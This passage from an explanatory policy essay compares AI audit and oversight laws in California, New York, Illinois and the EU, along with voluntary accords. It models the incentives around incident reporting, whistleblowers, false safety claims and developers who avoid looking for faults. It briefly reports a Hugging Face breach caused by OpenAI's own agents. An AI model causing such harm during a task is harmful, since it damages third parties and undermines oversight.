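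California enacted two laws in September that are meant to improve AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated auditor can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency's procedures for removing a designation must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and poor record-keeping. The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

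Under SB 813, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This limit is sensible because passing a weak audit doesn't prove that a developer was careful. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an audit. Penalties are up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

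The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a developer with more than about $8.5bn in turnover, the maximum fine exceeds $254m. But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the rules, and a developer may not have broken any if nobody could have found the fault. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories have to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed.

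Two other arrangements depend on companies keeping their promises. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. American regulators already place staff inside large banks and nuclear plants. An evaluator who is there every day is more likely to notice a risky experiment or a change to a model than one who visits once a year. But if the company can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator has to worry about losing access.

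| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Published report; penalties of up to $1m, then $3m, for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | No automatic penalty; courts can consider the audit |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Nobody | Penalties of up to $1m, then $3m, for violations |
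| EU powers over general-purpose models | European Commission | European Commission | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| White House Accord | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Left to Anthropic and OpenAI | Left to Anthropic and OpenAI | No legal penalty |

Only the European arrangement takes the choice of auditor away from the company, as the Gujarat experiment did. The American laws mostly leave that choice with the company, as was the case in Gujarat before the experiment, but have better rules on conflicts of interest.

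### Reporting accidents

Disclosure can also raise the tracing chance. Even certain tracing would leave the developer in the worked example expecting to pay only $100m a year, too little to make it buy the true fix, but better tracing makes audits work with smaller penalties. With auditors who fail 70% of cosmetic fixes and 5% of true ones, a failed audit has to cost

($190m − tracing chance × $100m) / 0.65

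This falls from $254m at a tracing chance of 25% to $215m at 50% and $138m at 100%.

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident happened, so it doesn't cover incidents the developer never notices. It would have made little difference in the first days after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

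Reports from victims can fill some of this gap. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets both companies and members of the public report possible incidents to the state's emergency office (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). If five hospitals report the same unexplained loss of records and all use the same model, an official can look for a connection that none of the hospitals would have seen. Officials also need to share what they learn, because a victim can't sue on the basis of a report that stays in a government file.

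### Employees and false claims

Employees may know things an auditor can't find out, such as whether the engineers believed in their own fix. Suppose five engineers know that a fix is cosmetic, and each has an independent 10% chance of telling the auditors in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is then 41%. If the auditors alone catch only 20% of cosmetic fixes, these reports raise the share that fail the audit to 53%. The necessary cost of failing drops from $1.1bn to about $345m. Protecting employees could therefore improve a weak audit more than many extra tests would.

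Illinois bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report problems internally. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest also paying people who reveal that a company has misled its auditors. American securities regulators already pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in large cases. On a $254m penalty, that would be between $25m and $76m, enough to make up for a lost career. Large rewards can also attract false reports, which take time to investigate. Rewards also won't expose a failed fix if the engineers sincerely believe it worked.

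Governments can also punish companies for misleading claims about safety. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising in general. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests.

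A case about hidden failures would be harder to prove. The FTC could compare Workado's number with a test result, but a claim that a system is "safe and reliable" is less definite. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. Punishing false claims may lead companies to make even vaguer ones, so the rule works best if developers also have to make specific claims. They might have to state, for example, which faults they looked for, how they looked and how often they found them. The good-faith exception would also usually protect a developer that honestly mistakes a cosmetic fix for a real one.

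### The developer that doesn't look

A developer that must report the faults it finds may decide not to look for them. Anthropic's search of its own records after the Hugging Face breach brought it bad publicity that a less thorough company would have avoided.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has the fault in the worked example. A search costs $5m and would certainly find it, after which the developer has to report the fault and buy the $200m true fix. If the developer doesn't search, auditors have a 70% chance of finding a fault that is there, and then it has to buy the fix anyway. If nobody finds the fault, the developer expects to pay $25m in damages. Its expected costs are

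Search: $5m + 50% × $200m = $105m

Don't search: 50% × (70% × $200m + 30% × $25m) = about $74m

So the developer doesn't search for faults. Fining it for every fault that comes to light gives it even less reason to search, because searching raises its chance of paying the fine from 35% to 50%, and no increase in the fine changes this. But if the fine applies only to faults that auditors find first, searching becomes the cheaper choice once the fine exceeds about $89m.

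American aviation has used a similar rule for decades. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. As a result, investigators learn about dangerous mistakes that pilots might not otherwise have reported.

Regulators could waive fines for faults that AI developers report before anyone is hurt, while victims would keep their right to sue if a fault later harmed them. The waiver would have to depend on a proper repair, or developers could escape the fine with a cosmetic fix. Regulators could also require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to search them regularly. Auditors can check that a search took place more easily than they can find the faults themselves, but they would still have to judge whether the developer designed the search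 to find anything.
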